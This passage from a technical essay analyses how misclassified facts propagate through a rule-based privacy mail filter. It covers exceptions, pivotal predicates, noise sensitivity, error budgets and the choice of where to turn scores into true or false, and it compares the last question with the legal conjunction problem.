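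Errors with a common cause therefore make missed conclusions less frequent. In the earlier example of scanned attachments, the classifiers misread h in 40 of 1,000 messages, i in 40, and both in 25. At least one of the two readings is wrong in 40 + 40 − 25 = 55 messages, compared with about 78 if the errors were independent.

The same overlap weakens the protection against false conclusions. When h, i and x are all false, classifiers with independent errors wrongly stop the message about eight times in a million. If they always err together, they stop it 2% of the time. All three might misclassify an internal newsletter with an invented patient story.

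Counting how often pairs of errors coincide narrows the range. Suppose three predicates each have an error rate of 2%, and any two are wrong together on 1% of messages. From the error rates alone, the chance of at least one error is between 2% and 6%. With the pair counts, it is between 3% and 4%. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra study how to find, in general, the tightest possible bounds when some of the joint probabilities are known. Their method, which goes back to the logician Theodore Hailperin, divides the cases by exactly which events occur and finds the smallest and largest totals consistent with the known probabilities.

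### An error budget

Adams's limit can also be used to set a target error rate for each predicate. In a system with five predicates, keeping each error rate below 0.2% keeps wrong verdicts below 1%, however the errors are related. By the 3/n rule for error-free tests, confirming a rate below 0.2% takes about 1,500 labelled examples per predicate with no mistakes.

Assuming independence would hardly relax this requirement. Five independent classifiers could each have an error rate of 0.201% and still meet the target.

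The budget doesn't have to be split equally. If health information and identity are hard to recognise, the designer could allow each 0.4%, which would reduce the requirement to 750 examples each. But the other three predicates would then share the remaining 0.2%, and confirming about 0.067% for each would take 4,500 examples per predicate. An uneven split makes sense mainly when a predicate such as x comes from a simple lookup that rarely fails.

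Each test also has up to a 5% chance of passing a classifier that is over budget. By the same addition rule, the five tests together have up to a 25% chance of passing at least one bad classifier. To bring this down to 5%, each test needs 99% confidence, which takes about 2,300 error-free examples. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a book that uses the same formula for rare software bugs, recommends looking for a test that makes the failure more frequent. If a targeted test raises the failure rate from 1% to 30%, the number of runs needed to confirm a fix falls from 458 to 13. Difficult messages can likewise make classifier errors more frequent, although the error rate on them won't be the rate in ordinary traffic.

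If the only aim is to keep wrong verdicts below 1% of current traffic, the tester can do much less work by drawing 300 random messages and checking all five readings on each. If every reading is correct, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of messages contain a misreading. The separate budget is worth the extra work when several rule sets share the same classifiers, or when different suppliers provide the classifiers and each supplier needs a target. It also matters when forbidden messages are rare, because 300 random messages then include too few of them to show how often the filter misses one.

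### Why the limit is often too high

In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, Adams's limit was 600 wrong verdicts, far more than the roughly 50 that the filter made. Most messages had two false predicates, so misreading one of them did not change the verdict. For the 200 forbidden messages, which the filter is meant to stop, the limit is still 6% but is nearly exact, since the actual miss rate is 5.9%.

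The limit is also higher than necessary when premises are redundant. Suppose three classifiers answer the same question, each wrong 10% of the time, and the system goes with the majority. Adding their error rates gives a limit of 30% wrong answers. But a majority is wrong only if at least two classifiers are wrong, so 30 errors per 100 questions can produce at most 15 wrong answers. Adams and Levine generalise this by giving each premise a weight. The weight depends on the groups of premises that include this one and whose removal would undo the conclusion, where removing only part of the group would not. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such group, or zero if there is none.

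The Stanford Encyclopedia works through a case with four premises, p, q, r and s, and the conclusion "p, and either q or r". The premises' uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, which add up to 9/11. Since p is indispensable, its weight is 1. Either q or r can be missing but not both, so each has a weight of ½. The premise s is irrelevant, so its weight is zero. The weighted sum is 1/11 + 1/11 + 1/11 = 3/11, a third of the original limit of 9/11.

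Rules can also provide redundancy if they restrict which facts can occur together. Konathala and colleagues tested several systems on sudoku puzzles with handwritten digits, where a misread digit often clashes with another in its row, column or box. The systems recovered from 88% to 95% of the reading errors. The filter lacks this redundancy for h, i and x, because every combination of them can occur in a real message.

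Even the weighted limit assumes the worst possible relation between errors. In the majority example, the majority's error rate reaches 15% only if, whenever any classifiers are wrong, exactly two are. If the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. Adams and Levine treat this difference as a measure of how much the conclusion depends on an unstated assumption of independence, which can only be tested empirically. The majority may do worse than 15% on a sentence whose wording misleads all three classifiers, because the limit applies to errors averaged over all questions.

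## Calculating the effect of exceptions, priorities and follow-on duties

In the first two rules, overlooking a fact can only let a message out, and inventing one can only hold a message back. An exception such as consent works the other way round: a false one removes a correct prohibition, and a missed one leaves a wrong prohibition standing. Withdrawn consent, which is an exception to the exception, turns the direction round again:

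| Predicate | Role | A false positive can | A false negative can |
|---|---|---|---|
| h, i, x | conditions of the prohibition | block a harmless message | release a forbidden one |
| c | exception | release a forbidden message | block a permitted one |
| w | exception to the exception | block a permitted message | release a forbidden one |

A further level, such as a medical emergency that allows sending despite a withdrawal, would behave like consent. *Defeasible Logic Programming*, by García and Simari, has an example with the same structure. A good price is a reason to buy a company's stock, but risk is a reason not to. A merger makes a company risky unless the partner is strong. If a classifier wrongly reports that the partner is strong, the program buys stock in a risky company.

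Reliability engineers have met this problem in fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) calls a tree "coherent" if every basic event contributes to the failure, and suggests looking for NOT gates as a quick test for non-coherent trees. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) explains that a NOT gate means a working component can help cause a failure.

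The filter's formula fails the quick test because it contains ¬c. This is easy to fix by having the classifier detect missing consent instead of consent, so that every predicate, when true, again favours the prohibition. Negating a predicate like this doesn't help when it favours the prohibition in some cases and permission in others. Suppose a patient's own consent counts only for adults and a parent's consent only for minors. Mistaking an adult for a minor then blocks a permitted message if the file contains the patient's own consent, but releases a forbidden message if the file contains only a parent's consent. No choice of cut-off can ensure that the age classifier's errors only block messages.

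### The rule set with 2% errors

We again assume that each of the five classifiers has a 2% false positive rate and a 2% false negative rate, with errors independent of the others. The reasoner applies the rules without error, so language models' difficulty with nested exceptions does not affect the calculation.

Take a message with health information that identifies a patient, goes to an external recipient and has no consent. Sending it is forbidden. The filter reaches this verdict if two things happen:

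- It reads h, i and x correctly, which has probability 0.98³ = 0.941.
- It does not find standing consent. It would find it only by reading c as true and w as false, which has probability 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so it avoids this with probability 0.9804.

The filter therefore forbids the message with probability 0.941 × 0.9804 = 0.923 and **misses the prohibition in 7.7% of such cases**, compared with 5.9% without rules 3 and 4. If the patient has consented and then withdrawn, the filter wrongly lifts the prohibition only when it detects the consent but misses the withdrawal. The probability of this is again 0.02 × 0.98, so the miss rate is also 7.7%.

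Now suppose the patient's consent is valid. The filter wrongly forbids the message if it reads h, i and x correctly, which has probability 0.941, but fails to detect standing consent. It detects standing consent only if it reads both c and w correctly, with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so it fails with probability 0.0396. Since 0.941 × 0.0396 = 0.037, **the filter wrongly forbids 3.7% of messages with valid consent**. Rule 4 accounts for about half of this, since the figure would be 1.9% if consent could not be withdrawn.

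Finally, suppose that only i is false, as in a message about an unnamed patient to an outside laboratory, and that there is no consent. To forbid it, the filter has to misread i, read h and x correctly, and not invent consent: 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.9804 = 0.019. **It wrongly forbids 1.9% of these messages.**

Real classifiers rarely err equally in both directions. With f and m again standing for the false positive and false negative rates, the first calculation becomes

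**chance of missing the prohibition = 1 − (1 − m(h))(1 − m(i))(1 − m(x))(1 − f(c)(1 − f(w)))**

The formula above includes only the consent classifier's false positives. The classifier's false negatives matter for messages with valid consent, where the chance of a wrongful block is (1 − m(h))(1 − m(i))(1 − m(x))(1 − (1 − m(c))(1 − f(w))). A tester can't calculate either probability from the classifiers' overall accuracy alone.

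The tester can multiply because each predicate appears once in the filter's formula. In the example with minors, age appears twice, so the tester would have to go through the possible combinations of readings and add the probabilities of those that give the wrong verdict. Five predicates have 32 combinations, which a program can check almost instantly.

Once an exception with priority applies, the evidence for the prohibition counts for little, because a priority ranks rules regardless of how well the facts support each one. Even with flawless classifiers for h, i and x, the filter would miss 1.96% of the prohibitions where there is no consent, because one false reading of c overrides the three correct readings. Adding more ways to detect health information would not reduce this error.

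Errors can also cancel each other out, which never happened to a forbidden message in a chain without exceptions. If the filter wrongly reports both consent and its withdrawal, the prohibition still applies. When the errors are independent, both occur together only four times in 10,000. But if the consent and withdrawal classifiers always went wrong together, for example on the same badly scanned form, a false report of consent would never release a forbidden message.

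### Pivotal predicates

A quicker way to get nearly the same results is to find the pivotal predicates in each case. A predicate is pivotal if misreading it alone would change the conclusion. The term comes from the study of Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) introduces it through elections, where a voter is pivotal if switching that one vote would change the winner.

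To find the pivotal predicates, one flips each predicate in turn and applies the rules again. For a message that is forbidden for lack of consent, h, i, x and c are pivotal. Flipping w makes no difference, because withdrawing consent that nobody gave changes nothing. Multiplying the number of pivotal predicates by the 2% error rate gives a good estimate of the chance of a wrong verdict:

| Message | Correct verdict | Pivotal | Estimate | Exact |
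|---|---|---|---|---|
| h, i, x true, no consent | forbidden | h, i, x, c | 8% | 7.7% |
| h, i, x true, consent withdrawn | forbidden | h, i, x, w | 8% | 7.7% |
| h, i, x true, valid consent | not forbidden | c, w | 4% | 3.7% |
| only i false, no consent | not forbidden | i | 2% | 1.9% |
| i false, valid consent | not forbidden | none | 0% | 0.08% |

In the first four rows, the estimate is also an upper limit that holds without independence. If the filter classifies the pivotal predicates in those rows correctly, the verdict is right regardless of how it classifies the rest, so Adams's theorem applies to the pivotal predicates alone. In the last row, the message is harmless for two separate reasons, so the verdict is wrong only if the filter falsely detects an identity and also either misses the consent or falsely detects a withdrawal. No single error is enough, so counting pivotal predicates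 gives zero. If the errors were correlated, the true figure could be as high as 2%.

The influence of a predicate is the share of cases in which it is pivotal. If all 32 combinations of the five predicates are equally common, h, i and x are each pivotal in six of them, and c and w in two each. These shares add up to 22/32, or about 0.69. This sum, called the total influence, is the average number of pivotal predicates per case.

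Assuming that all combinations of inputs are equally common simplifies the mathematics, but this is rarely true in an office. *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation* (Garban and Steif, 2011) also defines influence for inputs that are each true with some other probability p. With p = 10%, consent is pivotal nine times as often as withdrawal, although the two have the same influence at 50%. This is because withdrawal matters only when consent has been given, while mistakenly detecting consent can do harm in any case where there is none.

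### Ranking the predicates by the errors they cause

Influence by itself doesn't tell a designer which classifier to improve, since a predicate can be pivotal in many messages and hardly ever be misread. The ranking has to combine both, and it should use the system's own traffic:

1. Take the random sample of messages with correct labels for all predicates.
2. In each message, flip each predicate in turn, apply the rules, and record whether the verdict changes and in which direction.
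3. For each predicate, multiply the number of messages in which it is pivotal by its error rate, using the false negative rate where the predicate is true and the false positive rate where it is false.
4. Rank the predicates separately for missed prohibitions and for wrongful ones.

Take the earlier example of 10,000 messages, in which 200 meet all three conditions of the prohibition, 1,800 lack exactly one and 8,000 lack two. Now suppose that 120 of the 200 have no consent, 70 have valid consent and 10 have withdrawn consent. Of the 1,800, 1,200 go to internal recipients, 400 identify nobody and 200 contain no health information. Nothing is pivotal in the 8,000. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that there is no consent outside the first 200. With 2% errors throughout, the expected numbers of wrong verdicts are:

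| Predicate | Pivotal in forbidden messages | Missed prohibitions | Pivotal in permitted messages | Wrongful prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (external) | 130 | 2.6 | 1,200 | 24.0 |
| i (identifies) | 130 | 2.6 | 400 | 8.0 |
| h (health) | 130 | 2.6 | 200 | 4.0 |
| c (consent) | 120 | 2.4 | 70 | 1.4 |
| w (withdrawn) | 10 | 0.2 | 70 | 1.4 |

The totals are 10.4 missed and 38.8 wrongful prohibitions. The exact calculation, which includes messages with several errors, gives 10.0 and 39.6.

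The recipient leads the table only because its classifier is assumed to be as bad as the others. If x comes from an address lookup that fails once in 1,000 messages, it causes 0.1 missed and 1.2 wrongful prohibitions and drops to last place in both rankings. The designer should then work on h, i and c if missed prohibitions matter most, and on i if too much harmless mail gets stuck.

Most classifier errors don't appear in the table. The consent classifier wrongly detects consent in about 198 of the 9,920 messages that have none, but only 2.4 of these errors release a forbidden message. Its overall false positive rate is therefore risky to rely on. Messages in which consent is pivotal are about real patients and go to outsiders, so they are more likely to mention consent in ways that are easy to misclassify ("we are still waiting for her to sign"). If the false positive rate among those 120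 messages is 6% rather than 2%, false consent releases 7.2 of them and becomes the largest cause of missed prohibitions. The tester should measure each classifier's error rate again on the cases in which its predicate is pivotal, even if this takes more labelling.

### Noise sensitivity

Influence measures the effect of changing one input at a time, but a classifier can misread several inputs in the same message. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) distinguishes these two cases and measures the second by noise sensitivity, the probability that a function's output changes when random errors alter its inputs. For a rule set, this is the share of wrong verdicts.

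When all 32 combinations are equally common and the error rate is 2%, the filter's noise sensitivity is 1.34%. The total influence multiplied by the error rate is slightly higher, at 0.69 × 2% = 1.38%. This product is always an upper limit for uniformly distributed inputs, because one can introduce the errors one predicate at a time and the inputs stay uniformly distributed after each step, so each predicate adds at most its influence times its error rate. The limit is not guaranteed to hold for real traffic. In the example of 10,000 messages, the pivotal count was slightly below the exact number of wrongful prohibitions.

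Parity functions are the other extreme. If a rule forbade sending whenever an odd number of the five predicates were true, every predicate would be pivotal in every case, and by O'Donnell's formula 2% errors would make 9.2% of the verdicts wrong. The filter's error rate is much lower mainly because it forbids so few combinations. A rule set that never forbade anything would have a noise sensitivity of zero, so low noise sensitivity doesn't show that a filter catches what it should. This filter is wrong in 1.34% of all combinations but misses 7.7% of the prohibitions where there is no consent.

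The standard noise model flips true and false values with equal probability. *Boolean Functions with Biased Inputs* (Heidari, Pradhan and Venkataramanan, 2019) extends the calculation to inputs that are seldom true and to errors that are more common in one direction. Its formula depends on how often the input is true, how often the noisy copy is true, and the correlation between the two. In the earlier example, 5% of messages had consent and the classifier reported it in 6.8%. Although the classifier was right 98% of the time, the correlation between real and reported consent was only 0.83. For a predicate that is true half the time, the same accuracy gives a correlation of 0.96. The formula assumes that these three numbers are the same for every input. They will differ between predicates in a real rule set, so running the rules on labelled messages is usually more practical.

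### Duties that follow from a violation

Rule 5, the duty to notify the data officer, depends on the prohibition, which is the filter's own conclusion from the same five readings.

If the filter misreads a forbidden message and releases it, the program finds no prohibition on the release when it applies rule 5, so it derives no duty to notify. The missed prohibition and the missed notification have the same cause, so they occur together, in 7.7% of cases where there is no consent. Treating them as independent safeguards would give 7.7% × 7.7% = 0.6%, which underestimates the risk that both fail by a factor of 13.

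Multiplying rule by rule can also underestimate accuracy, as it can in a chain without exceptions. If the system monitors mail without blocking it, it recognises both the prohibition and the duty to notify in 92.3% of these cases, rather than the 85.1% that multiplication gives.

In a filter that does block messages, rule 5 is almost useless against misreadings. It applies when a person overrides a block or the mail server ignores one, because the filter has already classified the message as forbidden. It reports none of the forbidden messages that are sent because of a misread fact. To catch those, the organisation needs a second source of facts, such as a person who rereads a sample of sent mail or a check of consents against the patient register. A second model similar to the first would tend to repeat its mistakes.

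Longer sequences can turn one error into several duties. In the third step of the contract example from Governatori and colleagues, a customer who owes 5% interest and doesn't pay it owes 10%. Suppose a customer pays the invoice on time, but the classifier misses the payment. The program derives a duty to pay 5% interest. The customer sees no reason to pay it, so the classifier correctly reads that the 5% has not been paid, and the program derives a duty to pay 10%. If the classifier gets 2% of readings wrong, the chance that this single mistake leads to the doubled penalty is 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.9%.

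### Conflicting rules without a priority

The filter's rules have a priority for every conflict, but rule books often don't, and then a misread fact can leave the reasoner without a conclusion. In another example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency, with no priority given between them. If both apply, the logic derives neither the prohibition nor the duty, so entering is permitted in the weak sense that nothing proves it forbidden. A classifier that mistakes a delivery van for an ambulance can therefore remove the prohibition without creating a duty to enter.

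A statement is ambiguous if some reasoning supports it, other reasoning supports its opposite, and no priority settles the conflict. How this affects conclusions further along the chain depends on the logic. A logic that blocks ambiguity treats both the statement and its opposite as unproved, so later rules can still reach a firm conclusion. In a logic that propagates ambiguity, the ambiguity spreads to whatever depends on the statement.

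*Annotated Defeasible Logic* (Governatori and Maher, 2017) illustrates this with a trial. Evidence A suggests that the defendant was not responsible, and equally reliable evidence B suggests that the defendant was. Responsibility implies guilt, the defendant otherwise counts as not guilty, and a defendant found not guilty receives compensation. Under a blocking logic, the defendant is found not guilty and receives compensation, while under a propagating logic both questions remain undecided. Governatori and Maher consider neither result satisfactory and propose marking each condition in a rule with the kind of proof it needs. In their example, compensation requires innocence proved under propagation, which they associate with proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the defendant receives none.

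In their example both pieces of evidence are real. If one of them is a classifier's false positive, the three approaches compare as follows:

| | Only B is real, and the classifier invents A | Only A is real, and the classifier invents B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | guilty, no compensation | not guilty, compensation |
| Blocking | not guilty, compensation | not guilty, compensation |
| Propagating | both undecided | both undecided |
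| Marked conditions | guilt undecided, no compensation | guilt undecided, no compensation |

Blocking gets both conclusions right despite the error in one column and both wrong in the other, and nothing in the output indicates a problem. Propagation never gives a wrong answer here, but it fails to reach two correct conclusions. Which is better depends on how often the classifier falsely detects each kind of evidence and how much it costs to have a person review the undecided cases.

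Antoniou, Billington and colleagues suggest in *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics* that propagation may be preferable where wrong conclusions do serious harm, because it draws fewer of them. They also prove that their propagating logic proves nothing that the blocking version can't. If a mail filter releases every message it can't prove forbidden, switching to the propagating logic can therefore only release more messages. The more cautious logic makes the filter more cautious only if "undecided" is a separate result with its own treatment, such as holding the message for review. García and Simari's system has such a result, since it answers a question with yes, no, undecided or unknown.

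A designer may also switch between blocking and propagating ambiguity without noticing. According to *Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics* (2011), most defeasible logics block ambiguity, whereas the well-founded semantics, a standard way of defining what follows from a logic program, propagates it. Translating the rules in the obvious way from one kind of engine to the other can therefore change the effect of a misread fact.

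Which facts are pivotal also depends on whether the logic lets rules win as a team. Suppose two rules forbid an act and two permit it, and each prohibition outranks a different permission. With team defeat, which the logic in this example set uses, the prohibitions win together. Overlooking the facts behind one prohibition then removes the verdict, while overlooking those behind one permission changes nothing. In a logic where a single rule must beat all its opponents, neither side wins even when no facts are overlooked. Overlooking the facts behind one prohibition changes nothing, but overlooking those behind one permission lets the prohibition that outranks the other permission win.

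### Statuses that last

So far, each message has been judged separately, so an error affects only one verdict. Many norms depend on a status that one event starts and another ends, such as consent, a licence, a ban or a debt. The event calculus is a logic designed for reasoning about such changes. If the filter stores consent in the patient's record, a false reading remains in force until something ends it.

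Suppose an organisation sends 50 messages about a patient who never consented, and its filter detects consent with a false positive rate of 2%. If the filter checks each message afresh, it wrongly finds consent in one message on average. If it stores the first consent it finds, a single false positive makes it treat every later message as having consent too. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%, and on average the filter treats 19 of the 50 messages as having consent.

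The long-run effect depends on how quickly false statuses end. If a false status starts with probability a per message while there is none, and ends with probability b per message once it exists, then

**share of messages under a false status = a / (a + b)**

With a = 2% and b = 10%, so that the check removes one false consent in ten per message, the share is 17%. To reduce it to the 2% that fresh readings would give, the designer could raise b to 98%, which amounts to checking the consent at nearly every message, or keep b at 10% and reduce a to 0.2%. A reading that starts a lasting status therefore needs much stronger evidence than one that affects a single message, and an expiry date on stored consents limits the damage when such a reading is wrong.

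Errors follow a different pattern when a filter misses the end of a status. Suppose that 100 patients withdraw their consent and the organisation later prepares 50 messages about each. A filter that reads each withdrawal once and misses 2% of them will wrongly find consent for two patients in all 50 of their messages, making 100 errors in total. A filter that checks for the withdrawal again at every message, with the same 2% miss rate, would also make about 100 errors in 5,000 messages, but they would be scattered over many patients. The average error rate per message is the same for both filters, so it doesn't show that the first leaves two patients with no protection at all.

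Obligations can last in the same way. In Governatori and colleagues' notation for sequences of duties, a duty that arises from a violation stays in force "until it is satisfied, or violated". A person who never hears of a false duty is unlikely to satisfy it, so the system will probably record a violation and trigger the next duty in the sequence.

Correcting the original reading does not always undo its consequences. A program can withdraw the conclusions it derived from a false fact if it recorded which ones they were, but it can't recall an email it has sent. Training is also hard to undo. Neufeld uses the reasoner's verdicts to punish a learning agent for forbidden moves, so that it learns to avoid them. The labels in Neufeld's game are exact, but if a classifier supplied them and regularly mistook a permitted move for a forbidden one, the agent would presumably learn to avoid that move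 and keep avoiding it after someone repaired the classifier, until further training changed its behavior.

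## Turning scores into true or false before, during or after inference

A filter has to either send a message or block it, so at some point a cut-off must turn scores into a yes or no. The designer can apply the cut-off to each predicate before any rule runs, to an intermediate conclusion such as "personal health data", or only to the final probability that sending is forbidden. The example message scored 0.9 for health information, 0.8 for identity, 0.95 for an external recipient, 0.3 for consent and 0.1 for withdrawal. With a cut-off of 0.5 throughout, the three choices give three different results:

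| Where the cut-off applies | What the later rules receive | "Forbidden" | The message is |
|---|---|---|---|
| every predicate | h, i, x true; c, w false | true | blocked |
| "personal health data" only | d true instead of 0.72 | 0.69 | blocked |
| the final conclusion only | all the scores | 0.499 | sent |

The figures are calculated as if the scores were independent probabilities. There is a 0.72 chance that the message is personal health data, a 0.95 chance that the recipient is external and a 0.73 chance that there is no standing consent, so the chance that all three are true is 0.72 × 0.95 × 0.73 = 0.499.

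Early cutting can hide uncertainty, as in the first row, where the verdict is a plain "forbidden" even though the message is about as likely to be permitted. The example doesn't show that late cutting gives better verdicts, because the last result is so close to 0.5 that an identity score of 0.81 would have reversed it.

Early cutting, with every predicate cut at 0.5, uses only the most probable combination of facts, whereas late cutting counts all 32 combinations. For this message, the most probable combination is health information, an identified person, an external recipient, no consent and no withdrawal. It has a probability of 43.1%, and it makes sending forbidden. Sending is also forbidden under two other combinations, which add 6.8%, and permitted under the remaining 29, which total 50.1%.

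Applying the cutoff during inference discards the doubt about h and i but keeps the doubt about x and consent. It can also make a small change in a score cause a large change in the result. If h and i both scored 0.7, their product would be 0.49, so "personal health data" would become false and the probability of "forbidden" would be 0. Raising the score for i to 0.72 would increase the product to 0.504 and the probability of "forbidden" to 0.69. Without the intermediate cutoff, the same change would raise that probability from 0.34 to 0.35.

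### What early cutting gains

Turning scores into true or false before inference is fast, because the reasoner applies the rules once to one set of facts. If the reasoner carries probabilities through the rules instead, it can, in the worst case, have to consider every combination of facts. There are 32 combinations for five predicates and about a million for 20.

It also gives plain explanations. A sender who is told "We blocked this because it describes a diagnosis, names the patient, goes to an outside address and has no consent on file" can check and dispute each reason. A probability of 0.499 is harder to dispute, although a system can list the scores behind it.

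Another advantage is that designers can use the defeasible logics, Prolog programs and constraint solvers described so far, which take true or false facts as input and are guaranteed to derive exact conclusions from them. A designer who carries probabilities through inference needs a different engine, or has to run an exact engine many times.

When the scores are near 0 or 1, turning them into true or false early changes the result very little. If h, i and x each scored 0.99 and c and w each scored 0.01, the probability of "forbidden" would be 0.96, and rounding it up to "true" would rarely matter.

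Adams's theorem gives a quick test for whether early and late cutting agree. If the scores are calibrated, a score of 0.9 rounded to true has an uncertainty of 0.1, and the probability that the early verdict is wrong is at most the sum of these uncertainties. With a final cut-off of 0.5, early and late cutting must therefore agree whenever the sum is less than 0.5. In the example, the uncertainties of the pivotal predicates h, i, x and c add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.65, so the test can't show whether the two agree. A system could run this test on every message, cut early when the sum is less than 0.5, and calculate probabilities only for the rest.

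### What early cutting loses

The losses are largest when one rule combines many middling scores. If ten independent predicates each score 0.6 and are all converted to true, a prohibition that requires all ten appears certain, although its real probability is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Early cutting errs in the other direction when any one of several routes can establish a conclusion. If the three routes to health information (diagnosis, prescription and laboratory result) each score 0.4, early cutting makes all three false, so the conclusion is false too. But if the three are independent, the chance that at least one is present is 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%.

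Cutting scores early also makes different cases look the same. The example message and the one with scores near 0 and 1 both come out as "forbidden", so a reviewer with time to check only one blocked message can't tell from the verdicts which is more doubtful.

One might hope to repair all this by choosing a better cut-off for each predicate, but no choice of cut-offs can reproduce a cut at the end. Suppose that x is certain and that there is certainly no consent, so that only h and i matter, and compare three messages:

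| Score for h | Score for i | Probability of "forbidden" | Cut at the end (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | block |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.52 | block |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.41 | send |

The filter blocks the message in the top row only if the cut-off for i is at most 0.75, and the message below it only if the cut-off for h is at most 0.55. With those cut-offs, it also blocks the message in the bottom row. The score that one predicate needs depends on how certain the others are, and a fixed cut-off can't account for that.

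### The same dispute in court

Lawyers have argued about this since the 1970s under the name "conjunction problem". In a civil case, the plaintiff has to prove a claim on the balance of probabilities, which people usually read as a probability above 0.5. The law divides a claim into elements, which for negligence might be that the defendant breached a duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the plaintiff suffered damage. If each of these three elements has a probability of 0.6 and they are independent, the whole claim has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216.

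Whether the claimant wins depends on which of two conditions the court applies. *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) describes both. Under the "each element" condition, she wins if and only if every element passes the threshold. Under the "whole claim" condition, she wins if and only if the claim as a whole passes it. With each element at 0.6 and the whole claim at 0.216, she wins under the first condition and loses under the second. In the filter, applying the threshold to every predicate corresponds to the "each element" condition, and applying it only to the conclusion corresponds to the "whole claim" condition.

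Schwartz and Sober, a law professor and a philosopher, argue that the paradox comes from two words, "and sufficient". If proving each element is necessary for winning but not sufficient, the two conditions no longer conflict. A conjunction can't be more probable than any of its parts, so if the whole claim passes the threshold, each element does too. They credit the idea to Dale Nance, who published it in 1986. They also report that jury instructions in most US jurisdictions are compatible with it, although forms on which jurors give a separate verdict for each element leave some ambiguity.

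The drawback is that plaintiffs must prove each element to a probability well above 0.5. With four independent elements, each needs a probability of about 0.84 on average, and with ten, about 0.93. Schwartz and Sober accept this as a result of the arithmetic and think it is a mistake to feel that it is unfair.

They also think that the figure of 0.216 exaggerates the difficulty because elements are seldom independent. The general rule for two events is

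**P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B)**

and the first factor can be much higher than P(A) alone. Breaching a duty implies that the duty existed, so once the breach is proved, the duty adds no further doubt. Negligent acts also tend to cause harm. Suppose that each of the three elements has a probability of 0.6 taken alone, but that causation rises to 0.8 if there was a breach, and damages to 0.95 if there was both a breach and causation. The claim then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.456. This is more than twice 0.216, though the plaintiff still loses.

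Dependence between predicates can matter just as much in the filter. If the example message were certain to contain health information whenever it identified someone, "personal health data" would have a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.72. The probability of "forbidden" would then rise from 0.499 to 0.55, and the filter would block the message. Late cutting avoids the rounding error, but its verdict depends on an assumption about how the predicates are related.

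Some legal scholars defend the "each element" approach. Charles Nesson, whom Schwartz and Sober quote, wrote that jurors who find an element probable should "consider the element established, repress any remaining doubts about it" and move on to the next. He argued that this produces the most probable single story. If A has a probability of 70% and B of 60%, "both" has 42%, "only A" 28%, "only B" 18% and "neither" 12%. But the plaintiff loses if any of the last three stories is true, and together they have 58%. The filter's early verdict has the same weakness, since it relies on the most probable combination of facts, which at 43.1% is still more likely to be false than true.

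Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen propose that jurors should compare the two sides' explanations and choose the better one, so that a plaintiff's story with a probability of 0.4 beats a defendant's with 0.2. The remaining 0.4 belongs to explanations that neither side offered, and Schwartz and Sober object that many of these may favour the defendant. In their example, a man blames his stroke on a drug, and the manufacturer offers no other cause but shows that his experts used unreliable methods. The jury may find for the manufacturer without a rival story to compare. Jury instructions give the proposal some support in civil cases. Of the 47 jurisdictions Schwartz and Sober surveyed, 21 told jurors to apply a probability threshold, 17 told them to compare the two sides' cases, and nine were unclear. In criminal cases, no jurisdiction defined "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a comparison of stories.

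### Letting the weakest element decide

Another reply is that multiplication is the wrong operation. Clermont (2013), in *Death of Paradox*, argues that fuzzy logic, in which statements can be true to a degree, describes legal proof better than probability does. Under his rule, a claim is as strong as its weakest element. If a plaintiff proves fault to 0.6 and causation to 0.7, the claim's strength is 0.6 and she wins. A claim therefore passes the threshold exactly when every element does, however many there are.

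Clermont's argument begins with vagueness. A sloppily drawn circle is a circle to a degree of 0.9, which is different from having a 90% probability of being a perfect circle. He thinks fault, consent and good faith are also matters of degree. In his view, a court judging past events asks how firmly it believes each point, rather than how likely several uncertain events are to all happen.

Schwartz and Sober allow that fuzzy logic may be useful for vague concepts, but they deny that this justifies giving a conjunction the score of its weakest element. In one of Clermont's examples, there is a 60% chance that Tom was the perpetrator, and the perpetrator was 70% at fault. Clermont concludes that there is a 60% chance that Tom was legally at fault. Schwartz and Sober point out that this treats 70% fault as enough for liability and so rounds it up to 1. Ordinary multiplication then also gives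 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the example gives no reason to prefer the weakest-element rule. They also note that Clermont applies the rule to every reconstruction of the past, including yes-or-no questions that involve no vagueness, such as whether Tom was the perpetrator.

The filter does the same rounding when it turns 0.72 into "true". The rule also ignores the number of elements, so a hundred elements at 0.6 give the same result as one.

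Still, the weakest element gives the correct probability for the whole claim in one situation, when its truth guarantees the truth of all the others. Breach and duty are an example, because a breach is impossible without a duty. A conjunction can never be more probable than its least probable part, so Clermont's rule gives the highest probability that a claim could have. The plaintiff gets the benefit of assuming that her elements overlap as much as possible.

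For the example message, the rule would give "forbidden" a value of 0.7, because the absence of consent has the lowest score. Whether this makes sense depends on what the scores mean. If 0.8 for identity means that the message partly identifies someone, such as by giving initials and a ward, it may be reasonable to treat the score as a degree of truth. If 0.8 is the probability that the message identifies someone, Clermont's argument from vagueness doesn't apply.

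### Choosing the final cut-off from costs

A final cut-off of 0.5 is right only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Let p be the probability that sending is forbidden, B the cost of wrongly blocking a message and S the cost of wrongly sending one. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)B. Sending is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pS. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p)B is less than pS, and rearranging this gives

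**block if p > B / (B + S)**

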